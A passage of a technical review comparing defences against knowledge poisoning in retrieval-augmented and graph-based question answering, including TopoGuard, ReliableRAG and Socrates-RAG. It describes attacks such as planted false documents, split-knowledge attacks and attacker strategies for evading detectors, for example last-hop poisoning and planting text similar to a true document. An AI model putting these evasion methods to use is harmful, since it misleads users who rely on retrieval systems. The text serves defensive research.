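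Assuming that hops are independent probably overstates how often longer chains expose false evidence. If Sundby is a well-known town, the graph is likely to have its founding year, mayor and river, but if it is obscure, all three may be missing. Suppose half of false towns are well known, with d = 10%, and half are obscure, with d = 90%. The average d is still 50%, so a two-hop question still exposes a false first hop half the time. But a four-hop question exposes it only 64% of the time, compared with 88% when every hop is independent.

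If the attacker always picks a well-known town instead of a random one, checking a four-hop question exposes the false first hop only 27% of the time. Poisoning the last hop avoids that risk for questions of any length, as long as the true answer stays out of the subgraph.

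## TopoGuard: a score with a calibrated false-alarm rate

HoG-GRAG's rule checks only whether a hop has exactly one answer, so the operator can't trade missed attacks against false alarms. TopoGuard, a detector for ordinary RAG, has a threshold that the operator can adjust. It measures how closely the retrieved sentences resemble one another, without using sub-questions, converts the result to a score from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

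### Harmless documents that mislead together

Dahal and Xiong (2026) built *TopoGuard* to catch split-knowledge attacks, in which each document looks harmless and may even be true, but together the documents suggest something false. In their example, a user asks which major manufacturer is based in Seattle. One document says that Boeing has its main facilities there, another says that Seattle is a hub for drug trafficking, and a model that reads both may connect Boeing with the drug trade. The idea resembles InceptionRAG, except that the attacker doesn't have to write anything untrue.

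To see whether this works, they had GPT-4o mini write 50 examples and gave the documents to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, with no retrieval step. The model answered 48 of the 50 questions correctly from clean documents. With the attack documents, the false answer appeared in 17 responses, and the model declined to answer 18 times.

The 17 may be an overcount, because a response can contain the false answer while rejecting it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, a later paper on other defences, Dahal and Xiong (2026) checked by hand 20 cases in which a defence had apparently introduced the attacker's answer. In 14, the response mentioned that answer but didn't endorse it.

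The detection tests use a simpler attack. Each HotpotQA or MuSiQue question comes with two supporting documents, and the experimenters replaced one with a document that is on a relevant topic but has no real connection to the remaining one. They don't report whether these swaps lead a model to a false answer. TopoGuard's detection rates are therefore the share of altered contexts it detects, while HoG-GRAG's are the share it detects among questions that an attack had already made the system get wrong.

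### From sentences to a score

TopoGuard builds a new similarity graph for every question, separate from GraphRAG's knowledge graph. Each retrieved sentence is a node, and an edge joins two sentences if either is among the other's four nearest neighbours in meaning. The edge's weight is the cosine similarity of the two sentences' encodings, which is near 1 for sentences with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Negative values count as 0. The main tests use six sentences, three from each document.

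Conductance measures how easily a graph comes apart. For a group of nodes S,

φ(S) = (total weight of the edges leaving S) / (the smaller of vol(S) and vol(the rest)),

where vol adds up the edge weights at every node in a group. The conductance of the whole graph, φ, is the lowest value that any division into two groups gives. It is 0 for a graph in separate pieces.

Finding the best division is slow for large graphs, so TopoGuard uses an eigenvalue instead. Let W be the table of edge weights and D a diagonal matrix with each node's total weight. The normalised Laplacian is

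L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2).

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, λ₂, is 0 if the graph is in separate pieces and rises as the links between its parts get stronger. The score is

s = 1 − min(λ₂, 1).

Suppose we have four sentences, two from Ada's biography and two from a page about a town. If sentences from the same page have a similarity of 0.8 and sentences from different pages have a similarity of r, then the vector that gives 1 to the biography's sentences and −1 to the town's yields λ₂ = 4r / (0.8 + 2r).

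| Similarity between pages (r) | Conductance | λ₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dahal and Xiong recommend a variant that also compares the names in the two documents. It divides the number of names that appear in both documents by the number that appear in either. The final score gives 40% of the weight to the eigenvalue and 60% to the name comparison. If "Norrvik" appears on both of Ada's pages, the shared name lowers the score even when the pages are otherwise about different things.

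### The detection theorem

The paper includes a theorem about when the eigenvalue separates attacks from clean contexts. Suppose every attack graph has a conductance of at most δ and every clean graph has one of at least ε. Cheeger's inequality, a standard result, puts λ₂ between φ²/2 and 2φ. An attack then has a λ₂ of at most 2δ, and a clean context has one of at least ε²/2. The theorem's separation condition,

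ε ≥ 2√δ,

keeps the two ranges from overlapping. If attacks have conductance up to 0.04, for instance, clean contexts need at least 0.4.

A threshold halfway between the ranges leaves a margin of Δ = (ε² − 4δ)/4 on each side. The theorem bounds the probability of either kind of error by exp(−Ω(nΔ²/σ²)), where n is the number of sentences, σ measures noise in the encodings, and Ω hides a constant. When ε = 2√δ, the margin is 0 and the bound guarantees nothing, so in practice ε has to be well above 2√δ.

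Dahal and Xiong call this a heuristic bound. One step treats errors in the graph as independent, although edges that share a node affect each other. The separation condition is also a strong assumption about real text, since a single clean question with two unrelated-looking documents can break it.

The theorem predicts fewer errors with more sentences, but the results only partly match. At the 1% setting, the version without names caught 21.1% of attacks with one sentence per document, 75.3% with two, and 26.6% with three, after which the rate levelled off. False positives rose only to 1.15% with two sentences. The paper attributes the jump at two sentences to the graph having an edge between every pair of sentences at that size. That seems doubtful, because a six-sentence graph with four neighbours per sentence already joins at least 12 of the 15 pairs, and allowing more neighbours barely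 changed the AUC. The jump needs a better explanation, since 75.3% is more than twice the recommended variant's result.

### Setting the threshold

To calibrate the detector, an operator runs it on clean development questions and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. About 1% of similar clean questions should then trigger a false alarm. Calibration doesn't require examples of attacks, because the false-alarm rate depends only on clean questions. When Dahal and Xiong also used labelled attacks to calibrate, the detection rate changed by no more than 0.07 percentage points.

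The table gives the AUC as a percentage, and recall, another name for the true positive rate, at the 1% setting.

| Method | HotpotQA AUC | HotpotQA recall | MuSiQue AUC | MuSiQue recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoGuard, eigenvalue and names | 95.2% | 32.63% | 80.8% | 5.56% |
| TopoGuard, eigenvalue only | 93.2% | 26.55% | 80.8% | 5.73% |
| Average similarity of the sentences | 90.4% | 20.12% | 75.4% | 2.37% |
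| LlamaGuard 2 | 54.0% | 1.53% | 52.7% | 1.29% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector misses two-thirds of the HotpotQA attacks despite an AUC of 95.2%. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that would raise far too many false alarms, while recall at 1% depends on the few clean questions with the highest scores.

In the paper's main comparison, TopoGuard caught about 21 times as many HotpotQA attacks as LlamaGuard 2. But LlamaGuard 2 is a moderation model that detects unsafe content, and these documents contain none. Averaging the similarity of the sentences is a fairer baseline. On HotpotQA, the recommended variant's recall is about 12.5 points higher than this baseline's. A variant that looks for clusters gains 15 points and reaches 35.09% recall, but no theorem supports it.

 

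On clean HotpotQA test contexts, the recommended variant's false positive rate was 0.44%, less than half the target. The choice of calibration questions could account for much of that gap. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that a threshold of this kind achieves its target rate on average over many calibration sets, but the rate for any one set can be well off. With 1,000 clean calibration questions, only about ten lie above the threshold, and the true rate will usually fall between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 500, the range is about 0.3% to 2.0%.

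### Why real MuSiQue questions resemble attacks

In a separate test on clean questions, the recommended variant flagged 12 of 2,474 from HotpotQA (0.49%) and 10 of 1,180 from MuSiQue (0.85%). All 22 came from the quarter of questions in each dataset whose two documents were furthest apart in meaning. Within that quarter, the false positive rates were 1.94% for HotpotQA and 3.39% for MuSiQue.

Dahal and Xiong measure this distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two documents' average encodings. In HotpotQA, it averages 0.539 for clean contexts and 0.881 for attacked contexts. In MuSiQue, the averages are 0.717 and 0.917, so the gap is much smaller. The most spread-out quarter of clean MuSiQue contexts averages 0.947, which is higher than the average for attacked contexts.

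The reason is that the single-hop questions joined in MuSiQue need only share an entity, so their documents can be about quite different subjects. A biography of Ada and a history of Norrvik's town charter might have only the town's name in common. A reader needs only that name to get from one hop to the next, but it contributes little to the average meaning of either page. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all such questions, and most attacks then score below it too.

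Dahal and Xiong suggest that a detector could improve by using the question to infer which documents should be connected. A hop-by-hop check already does this, so it accepts the step from Ada to Norrvik's founding year even if the two pages are very different.

### Changed settings and attackers who adapt

A threshold calibrated on one configuration may not suit another. When Dahal and Xiong calibrated the threshold on six-sentence contexts and then retrieved ten sentences, the false positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 5.2% and 6.5% across versions of the detector. Calibrating on ten sentences and retrieving six lowered the rate to about 0.1%, but would also make the detector miss more attacks. A new encoder also needs a new threshold, although the AUC stayed between 91.5% and 95.2% with three encoders.

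They also tested attackers who know the detector and its threshold. These are the results for the recommended variant on HotpotQA:

| What the attacker does | Recall |
|---|---|
| Swaps in a disconnected document, with no attempt to evade | 33.0% |
| Adds three sentences from a random clean context | 56.8% |
| Adds the best of 32 candidate connecting documents | 37.5% |
| Adds documents that lie between the other two in meaning | 53.3% |
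| Swaps in a document similar to the one that remains | 1.4% |

The three attempts at padding seem to raise recall rather than lower it. But padding also lengthens the context while the threshold stays the same, and extra length alone raises scores on clean questions. Some of the apparent gain in recall may therefore come with more false alarms, which the test doesn't measure.

The problem in the last row is more serious for the attacks in earlier sections. A planted text about Ada's birth in Sundby closely resembles a true one about her birth in Norrvik, so GRAGPoison would probably escape TopoGuard in the same way. PoisonedRAG's texts cause a related problem because they closely match the question. When one of six sentences was of this kind, the eigenvalue version had an AUC of 0.455, slightly worse than guessing, but when three were, its AUC was 0.946.

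A detector in *Prevented is Not Protected* that examined retrieval scores had the opposite weakness. It stopped 59 of 60 harmful answers when the context had one poisoned passage, but none when it had five. Its threshold also had a nominal false positive rate of 1%.

### What the rates mean for an operator

Suppose a system receives 10,000 questions, of which 100 are poisoned. The table uses HoG-GRAG's rates for Microsoft GraphRAG on MuSiQue and TopoGuard's recall at its nominal 1% setting.

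| Rates applied | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoG-GRAG, MuSiQue (82.67%, 7.67%) | 83 | 17 | 759 | 10% |
| TopoGuard, HotpotQA (32.63%, 1%) | 33 | 67 | 99 | 25% |
| TopoGuard, MuSiQue (5.56%, 1%) | 6 | 94 | 99 | 5% |

These rows illustrate what a detector's setting means in practice, but they can't show which detector is better because the attacks and test questions differ. Going from the second row to the first would catch 50 more poisoned questions but raise 660 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra catch. That trade-off could be acceptable for a medical system in which a person reviews each alarm, and unacceptable for a search engine that refuses to answer whenever an alarm goes off.

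A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same poisoned and clean questions, with TopoGuard's threshold set to match HoG-GRAG's false positive rate.

TopoGuard and HoG-GRAG could also run in sequence. TopoGuard's graph calculation takes less than a millisecond, while HoG-GRAG calls a language model at every hop, and Dahal and Xiong suggest sending flagged questions to a slower check. If both detectors faced the same attack and made independent errors at the rates in the first two rows, requiring both to raise an alarm would catch about 27 poisoned questions and leave about 8 false alarms. The second check can remove false alarms, but it wouldn't run on the 67 poisoned questions that TopoGuard missed.

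### Giving a hop check a score

A hop check would have an adjustable threshold if it repeated each hop. The model could read the evidence for each hop ten times, with its randomness setting above zero, and the hop's score could be the share of readings that don't return exactly one answer. The question's score would be the highest among its hops. If all ten readings find both Norrvik and Sundby, the score is 1. If the only failure is one reading that overlooks Norrvik's founding year, the score is 0.1. The operator would then set the threshold using clean questions, as with TopoGuard.

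Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, use a related score to decide when a system has searched enough. They sample M answers, group those with the same meaning, and calculate

normalised entropy = −(1/log M) × Σ f log f,

where f is the share of samples in each group. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they all differ. Five answers of "Norrvik" and five of "Sundby" give 0.30. But ten replies of "no answer" also agree perfectly and give 0, so entropy alone would overlook the hop failures that make up most of HoG-GRAG's detections.

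A score helps only if false alarms score lower than real attacks. If 8% of clean questions have a harmless second answer that every reading finds, they all score 1, and no threshold can bring false alarms down to 1% unless it flags nothing. Dahal and Xiong had this problem when they scored contexts by shared names alone. The score took so few values that recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was zero, although the AUC was 83.6%. Adding the eigenvalue broke the ties. A hop check could break them by counting the sources behind each answer, but an attacker can plant extra sources.

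Questions with more hops would also score higher, since they have more chances of a bad hop. One remedy is to divide the permitted false alarms among the hops. For example, limiting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% at each of two hops keeps the total at or below 1%. Zhou and colleagues also divide an error budget, but they give each round of retrieval a different share.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

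Conformal methods turn this kind of calibration into a formal guarantee. To test a new question, the detector compares its score with those of n clean calibration questions and calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

TopoGuard raises an alarm if p is at most 1%. If four of 1,000 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,001, or about 0.5%, so it raises an alarm. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that, in outlier detection, the chance of flagging a clean case is guaranteed to stay within the chosen limit.

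This requires the new clean question to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which means its score is equally likely to hold any rank among theirs. Retrieving ten sentences after calibrating on six breaks that assumption. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. On MuSiQue, TopoGuard kept to its 1% false-alarm limit but missed 94% of attacks.

The calibration questions must also be clean, which is hard to ensure if someone has already poisoned the collection. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that hidden outliers usually make a detector too reluctant to flag anything. If ten of 1,000 supposedly clean questions are poisoned and have the ten highest scores, the threshold rises above every clean score and the detector will miss many attacks.

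Conformal calibration can also filter the claims in an answer. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split each answer into short claims and score each claim by how well some retrieved document matches both the claim and the question. The system deletes claims that score below a calibrated threshold. A 95% target guarantees that at least 95% of filtered answers contain no unsupported claim. This guarantee assumes that the questions are exchangeable and the calibration claims are labeled correctly, but the same language model wrote the answers and labeled the claims.

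Across three datasets and two models, the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 55.60–76.03% to 95.80–97.20%. That share includes answers with every claim deleted, and only 9.70–51.40% of answers had any content left. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, 71.72% of the answers that still had content were fully supported.

The small samples probably made the filter harsher. Each run calibrated on only 30 questions. At that size, the standard formula for a 95% target sets the threshold at the highest calibration score, so one unusual question can determine how much the system deletes everywhere else. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), a follow-up on systems that choose when to search again, found the same trade-off between support and the amount of content left.

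Neither guarantee holds if an attacker changes the evidence after calibration. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that claim filtering already loses reliability when the data shift or the context includes distracting material. A planted page that gives Sundby as Ada's birthplace would closely match both the question and the false claim, so the claim would score well and stay in the answer.

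## ReliableRAG and Socrates-RAG: using hops to choose evidence instead of raising an alarm

HoG-GRAG and TopoGuard try to detect poisoned evidence. ReliableRAG and Socrates-RAG instead use the hops of a question to choose which evidence to answer from, without warning of poisoning. ReliableRAG prefers facts that a language model rates as believable, while Socrates-RAG searches for a document that would settle a disagreement. Both work on collections of text rather than a stored knowledge graph, and neither paper tests its method against HoG-GRAG.

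### How ReliableRAG builds a chain

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 10 or 20 documents that come with each question in its test sets. A language model breaks each document into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Ada Lindqvist, born in, Norrvik). The triples look like relations in a knowledge graph, but the system keeps them in a list instead of joining them at shared entities.

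A second language model, the evaluator, scores each triple's credibility from 0 to 10. It is instructed to consider whether the subject and object exist, then whether the predicate relates them correctly, before choosing a score. In the worked examples, the claim that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0, and the same claim about Wilhelm Röntgen gets 10.

At each hop, the system combines credibility with relevance:

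score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility.

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the triple and a search query. The query is the question at the first hop, and the chain so far followed by the question at later hops. The weight α sets the balance, and 0.4 worked best in tuning.

The paper doesn't mention putting credibility and relevance on the same scale. Taken literally, the formula adds 0.6 for each extra point of credibility, while relevance can add only about 0.4 in total, so relevance would mostly just break ties. The example below divides credibility by 10 first, as the released code may also do. All the inputs are invented.

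| Triple | Credibility | Relevance, hop 1 | Score, hop 1 | Relevance, hop 2 | Score, hop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lindqvist, born in, Norrvik | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Already used | – |
| Ada Lindqvist, born in, Sundby | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Norrvik, founded in, 1621 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sundby, founded in, 1834 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

If the system keeps the three best triples at the first hop, it drops the false birthplace, even though that triple is the most relevant of the four. Another language model, the selector, then receives the remaining triples as a multiple-choice list, in which option A is to stop because the chain already answers the question.

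The system uses beam search, which follows several of the most probable options at once and keeps the best few chains after each hop. A chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities the selector gave its steps. If the selector gives Ada's birth in Norrvik a probability of 0.7 at the first hop and Norrvik's founding year 0.9 at the second, the chain's confidence is 0.63. Another chain might start with the founding year at 0.2 and add the birthplace at 0.8, for a confidence of 0.16. Both chains contain the same two facts, and the answering model can get 1621 from either.

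HoG-GRAG would have stopped at the first hop and reported two birthplaces. ReliableRAG discards Sundby and gives the answering model no indication that the documents disagreed.

The paper illustrates the method with a question about Leo Harris, whose handshake deal with Walt Disney let the University of Oregon use a cartoon character "created in 1934" as its mascot. In a planted document, the character is Mickey Mouse. ReliableRAG first picks a triple linking Donald Duck to the deal, then one dating Donald Duck to 1934. But another triple in the same example dates Mickey Mouse to 1928, so careful reading would rule out the false answer without credibility scores.

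### Perfect scores and real ones

Jiang and colleagues tested 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For the main results, they added one false document per question, written by a language model to support a wrong answer. In the "ideal" setting, they assigned the credibility scores themselves, giving 10 to the Wikipedia documents and 1 to the false one. In the other setting, the evaluator assigned them.

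The table shows exact match, the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word, with Llama 3 8B as the answering model.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, no false document | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary RAG, one false document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| Dropping documents that the evaluator scored low | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
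| ReliableRAG, evaluator's scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG, perfect scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |

When credibility scores are perfect, ReliableRAG in effect deletes the false document. Assuming each triple takes its document's score, a Wikipedia triple scores 0.54 higher on credibility than a false one, even after credibility is divided by 10, and relevance can offset at most about 0.4 of that. The bottom row therefore mostly measures how well ReliableRAG answers from clean documents. It does this better than ordinary RAG, especially on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which is useful but not the same as resisting poison.

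An operator would get the results in the row above, where ReliableRAG still had the highest accuracy. But its lead over dropping suspicious documents was only 1.7 points on HotpotQA, which could be chance, compared with 6.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 4.2 on MuSiQue. *CrAM*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues, uses the same kind of score to make the model pay less attention to documents with low credibility instead of dropping them. In this test, it reached 33.4% on HotpotQA with the evaluator's scores.

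The ablation has the same problem, because the full system used perfect credibility scores. Removing the credibility step lowered exact match from 53.4% to 37.8% on HotpotQA, from 45.4% to 30.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 29.1% to 17.2% on MuSiQue. With the evaluator's scores instead, the system beat the ablated version by only 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, and did 0.2 points worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

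A stronger evaluator improves results more. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simplified system that builds no chains and selects all its triples at once. It scored 29.5% on HotpotQA without credibility scores, 34.4% with scores from the default evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, and 41.3% with scores from the larger Qwen3.5-35B. The larger model more than doubled the gain, although the paper describes the differences between evaluators as relatively small. The weight α may also need changing, because the researchers tuned it with perfect scores, and noisy scores should probably get less weight.

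The evaluator separates true triples from false ones only weakly, with an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.86 for whole documents, even though the method is supposed to benefit from judging smaller pieces. The triple score may understate the evaluator's ability, because the test counted every triple from a false document as false. A planted page about Ada could correctly state that Norrvik is a town, and the test would penalize the evaluator for giving that triple a high score. The evaluator model, GLM-4-Flash, also wrote the false documents, which could bias its scores for them in either direction.

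A second version of ReliableRAG uses the chosen triples to vote for whole documents, which the answering model reads instead of the triples. With perfect scores, it did slightly better on HotpotQA, at 55.1%, but with the evaluator's scores it fell to 32.3%, below the simple method of dropping suspicious documents. Planted pages can also contain true facts, and one believable triple is enough to bring back the whole page, including the false claim.

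With perfect scores, following the chain hop by hop worked better than selecting 10 to 25 triples at once. The best single selection reached 47.5% on HotpotQA, 32.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 23.9% on MuSiQue, and following the chain added 5.9, 13.2 and 5.2 points. False triples were unlikely to be selected either way, so the gain came from finding the right true facts.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of false documents per question. With the evaluator's scores, CrAM and the document filter declined substantially as the number rose, while ReliableRAG lost little. With perfect scores, the version that reads whole documents improved slightly on HotpotQA. The researchers suggest that this version found correct facts inside the false documents. This seems unlikely, because the scoring would rank those facts at the bottom with everything else from the same documents. Small random differences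 between runs are a simpler explanation.

### Facts the evaluator has never seen

The evaluator is instructed to judge each triple from its internal knowledge. All three datasets come from Wikipedia, so it had a good chance of knowing the facts in these tests.

It would have no information about an ordinary person like Ada Lindqvist. Suppose it gives both of her claimed birthplaces a credibility of 0.5. With the relevance values from the earlier table, Norrvik scores 0.62 and Sundby, the false birthplace, ranks higher with 0.64. When credibility is tied, relevance determines the ranking, and an attacker can raise the relevance of a planted sentence by wording it like the question.

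Company records would often produce such ties. In the first scoring step, the model judges whether the subject and object are real and established. It cannot recognise a new employee or an internal project code, so it may give low scores to both the true and the false claims.

A recent change in the facts is worse than a tie, because the credibility score can then favour the outdated answer. A model trained before the University of Texas left the Big 12 would give a high score to the old conference and a low one to the new. Letting the answering model use its own knowledge has the same weakness. ReliableRAG asks about each fact separately, away from any persuasive text around it, which may make false claims easier to recognise but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

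Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, instead estimate each source's reliability by cross-checking it against the others. This could work for private or new facts, since it doesn't require anyone to have seen them before. But it needs several sources that cover the same facts, and an attacker who controls many of them can make them agree.

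### How Socrates-RAG searches for the missing fact

If the documents at hand can't settle a disagreement, better scoring won't help, and the system needs more documents. Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026), in *Socrates-RAG*, use the disagreement to decide what to search for:

1. List the rival answers and the premises that each one depends on.
2. Choose one unresolved premise that would separate the rivals, and write a search query for it.
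3. Add the three documents that best match the query.
4. If the answer is still open, use what the first search found to write a second query, and search again.
5. Give an answer with citations, or reply "Cannot Determine".

For Ada's question, the rival answers might be 1621 and 1834. They depend on different birthplaces, so the unresolved premise is where she was born. The first search is for an authoritative record of her birth. If that record gives Norrvik as her birthplace, the second search is for Norrvik's founding date. This resembles HoG-GRAG's search of the full graph, but Socrates-RAG chooses its own premises and doesn't need ready-made sub-questions.

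Putting "Norrvik" into the second query makes it much harder for planted pages to crowd out the true one. The search program in Zhao and colleagues' experiment counts the words that a query and a document share. Suppose the query is "Ada Lindqvist birthplace town founding year", and several planted pages contain all six words. Each planted page scores 6, while a page on Norrvik's history that contains only "town", "founding" and "year" scores 3, so three planted pages fill all the places in the search results. For the query "Norrvik founding year", the history page scores 3 and the planted pages score 2, so the history page comes first however many copies of them the attacker adds.

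This protection depends on what the planted pages contain. GRAGPoison's main text includes the name Norrvik in a denial that Ada was born there. A page with that denial and the words "founding year" would also score 3, and enough such pages could displace the true page from the selected evidence.

Before the system releases an answer, a program checks the cited documents. They must include either a signed official record that gives the answer directly, or one signed record for the first hop and another for the second. Otherwise the system abstains, whatever the language model concluded. This check relies on attackers being unable to produce a page that looks like a signed record.

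### Forty-eight invented worlds

To test the search strategy, Zhao and colleagues wrote 48 small fictional worlds about people, archives and vaults. Because the facts were invented, no model could have learned them in training. Each question started with four documents: a provisional notice, two planted pages that supported the same false answer, and a guide to verification. The wider collection held three more planted copies, some irrelevant pages and the signed records that determined the correct answer.

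In half of the worlds, one signed record gave the answer. In the other half, the signed record gave only the correct archive and a storage rule, and the system had to search again to find the vault.

The control was query expansion, in which a language model writes search queries meant to find more relevant material. It used the same model, search program, number of searches, answering prompt and release check as Socrates-RAG. Only the instructions for writing the queries differed, so the comparison is much fairer than one with a system that can't search.

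| Result | Socrates-RAG | Query expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, one-hop worlds | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Correct, two-hop worlds | 21 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Correct overall | 45 | 38 |
| Abstained | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Output tokens | 121,771 | 66,346 |

The whole difference comes from the two-hop worlds. In seven of the eight worlds that only Socrates-RAG solved, its first search found the signed record and its second used the archive or rule named in that record. Query expansion kept searching with broad terms about the person, the archive and the vault, and mostly retrieved more planted copies. In the one world that only query expansion solved, Socrates-RAG repeated its first search.

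Each system answered correctly whenever it found the deciding records, so the more accurate system's advantage came from finding them more often. It used nearly twice as many output tokens and took about 60% more time.

An exact test on the nine worlds where only one system succeeded gives p = .0391. This result is fragile, because p would have been .070 if Socrates-RAG had missed one of the eight worlds where only it succeeded. The worlds also came from a single template, so the 24 two-hop worlds are closer to versions of one problem than to 24 different problems. Each system ran once on each world.

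Query expansion did nearly as well as Socrates-RAG in two earlier trials with 12 worlds each. In the first, the starting documents showed the exact record and rule numbers, so a query could copy the number. Socrates-RAG solved 12 worlds and query expansion solved 11. In the second, the documents showed only what kind of source was authoritative, but the model often worked out that it should look for an official registry. Both methods solved 11. Naming the premise seems to matter mainly when nothing in the first documents points to the second record.

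The paper also states a theorem, which follows almost directly from its assumptions. It covers questions whose deciding records can be found with at most two premise searches but not by rewording the original question. It also assumes that the system always answers correctly when it has those records and abstains otherwise. Under these assumptions, the system answers every such question correctly with premise searches and none by repeating the question. The theorem doesn't cover query expansion by a capable model, so only the experiment provides evidence on how premise searches compare with it.

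### RobustRAG and TrustRAG

Zhao and colleagues ran two established defences on the same 48 worlds. RobustRAG was wrong in all 48, while TrustRAG was wrong in 24 and abstained in the other 24. Both can use only the documents they start with, which here didn't include the deciding record.

RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), stops a few bad passages from controlling the answer. The language model answers from each passage separately, so a planted passage can't influence how the model reads the others. In one version, a program then counts the keywords in these answers, discards the rare ones, and asks the model for a final answer based on the rest. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, so a single planted passage can't introduce a keyword on its own.

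Unlike HoG-GRAG, this design lets the researchers prove, for some questions, that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in one of the ten passages. With the keyword version and a Mistral model, they could prove this for 38% of questions from RealtimeQA, a set based on recent news. Accuracy without an attack was 71%.

The guarantee requires enough good passages, and Xiang and colleagues state that the problem is only meaningful when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. The invented worlds began with two planted pages and no record that settled the question, so the false answer won the vote.

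(ReliabilityRAG, from a partly overlapping team, relies on search rank as well as agreement. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, argue that search engines have spent decades learning to resist manipulation. The RobustRAG paper had declined to trust rank because attackers can influence it. Despite the similar name, this system is unrelated to ReliableRAG.)

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is meant for cases where most of the retrieved passages are planted. It divides the passages into two groups by their encodings and looks for a suspiciously tight group, since passages written for the same attack tend to resemble each other. It also measures word overlap to help avoid discarding good passages. The language model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and answers from whichever source seems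 more reliable.

The second stage matters most when there is only one planted passage and therefore no group to find. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1 8B, PoisonedRAG with one planted passage in five succeeded on 47% of questions after the grouping stage and 18% after both stages. With two planted passages, grouping alone reduced the success rate to 2%.

In the invented worlds, the second stage had no knowledge to use because no model knew the facts. TrustRAG depends on the model's memory, as ReliableRAG's evaluator does, although abstaining in half of the worlds was better than giving the false answer.

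The two scores of 0 out of 48 don't show how well either defence works in its intended use, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that they do. The wrong-answer counts are also hard to compare with Socrates-RAG's, because these two systems ran without the release check. None of the starting documents was a signed record, so the check would have turned all 72 wrong answers into abstentions.

The approaches could be combined. Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on one-hop questions and suggest splitting multi-hop questions into sub-questions and defending each separately. A search like Socrates-RAG's could first find more documents for each sub-question, and a vote could then limit the influence of any false ones.

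### Compared with a hop-level alarm

| | HoG-GRAG | ReliableRAG | Socrates-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must it choose an answer? | No, if the repair finds no complete chain | Yes | No |
| Where does new evidence come from? | The full graph, after an alarm | Nowhere; it uses the documents already retrieved | Up to two searches of the text collection |
| What if all reachable evidence is poisoned? | It accepts a false chain that has one answer at every hop | It answers from the highest-ranked false facts | It abstains, unless a false page passes as an official record |

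ReliableRAG has to choose some evidence because it ranks triples against each other and sets no minimum score. If every available fact about Ada has a credibility of 0.1, the top-ranked ones still go to the selector. A minimum score would let the system decline to answer, but it would also reject true facts outside the evaluator's knowledge.

HoG-GRAG can end without an answer, but it doesn't always do so when the evidence is inconclusive, as the Old Trafford case showed. Socrates-RAG's release check would have required a record that settled the date. This check leads to more abstentions, and an abstention doesn't show that the system noticed an attack, since a missing document produces the same reply.

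Socrates-RAG needs a visible conflict to start searching for new evidence, and every world in Zhao and colleagues' test contains one. The test therefore doesn't show how often the system would search unnecessarily or abstain when the first documents were already correct. HoG-GRAG's detector could trigger the search. A hop ambiguity already includes the rival answers and the sub-question on which they differ, which is most of what Socrates-RAG needs for its first query.

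Neither form of search can recover a fact that the attacker has removed everywhere. If every page now gives Sundby as Ada's birthplace, HoG-GRAG accepts the false chain to 1834. ReliableRAG builds the same chain with confidence, because no other birthplace is left to outrank the false one. Socrates-RAG abstains only if its release check can tell an official record from an ordinary page. In the invented worlds, the genuine records were signed and no attacker had forged one. Wikipedia articles are not signed, so an operator would first have to decide which sources count as official and find a way to verify them.

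## A building-regulations system: telling detection apart from refusal

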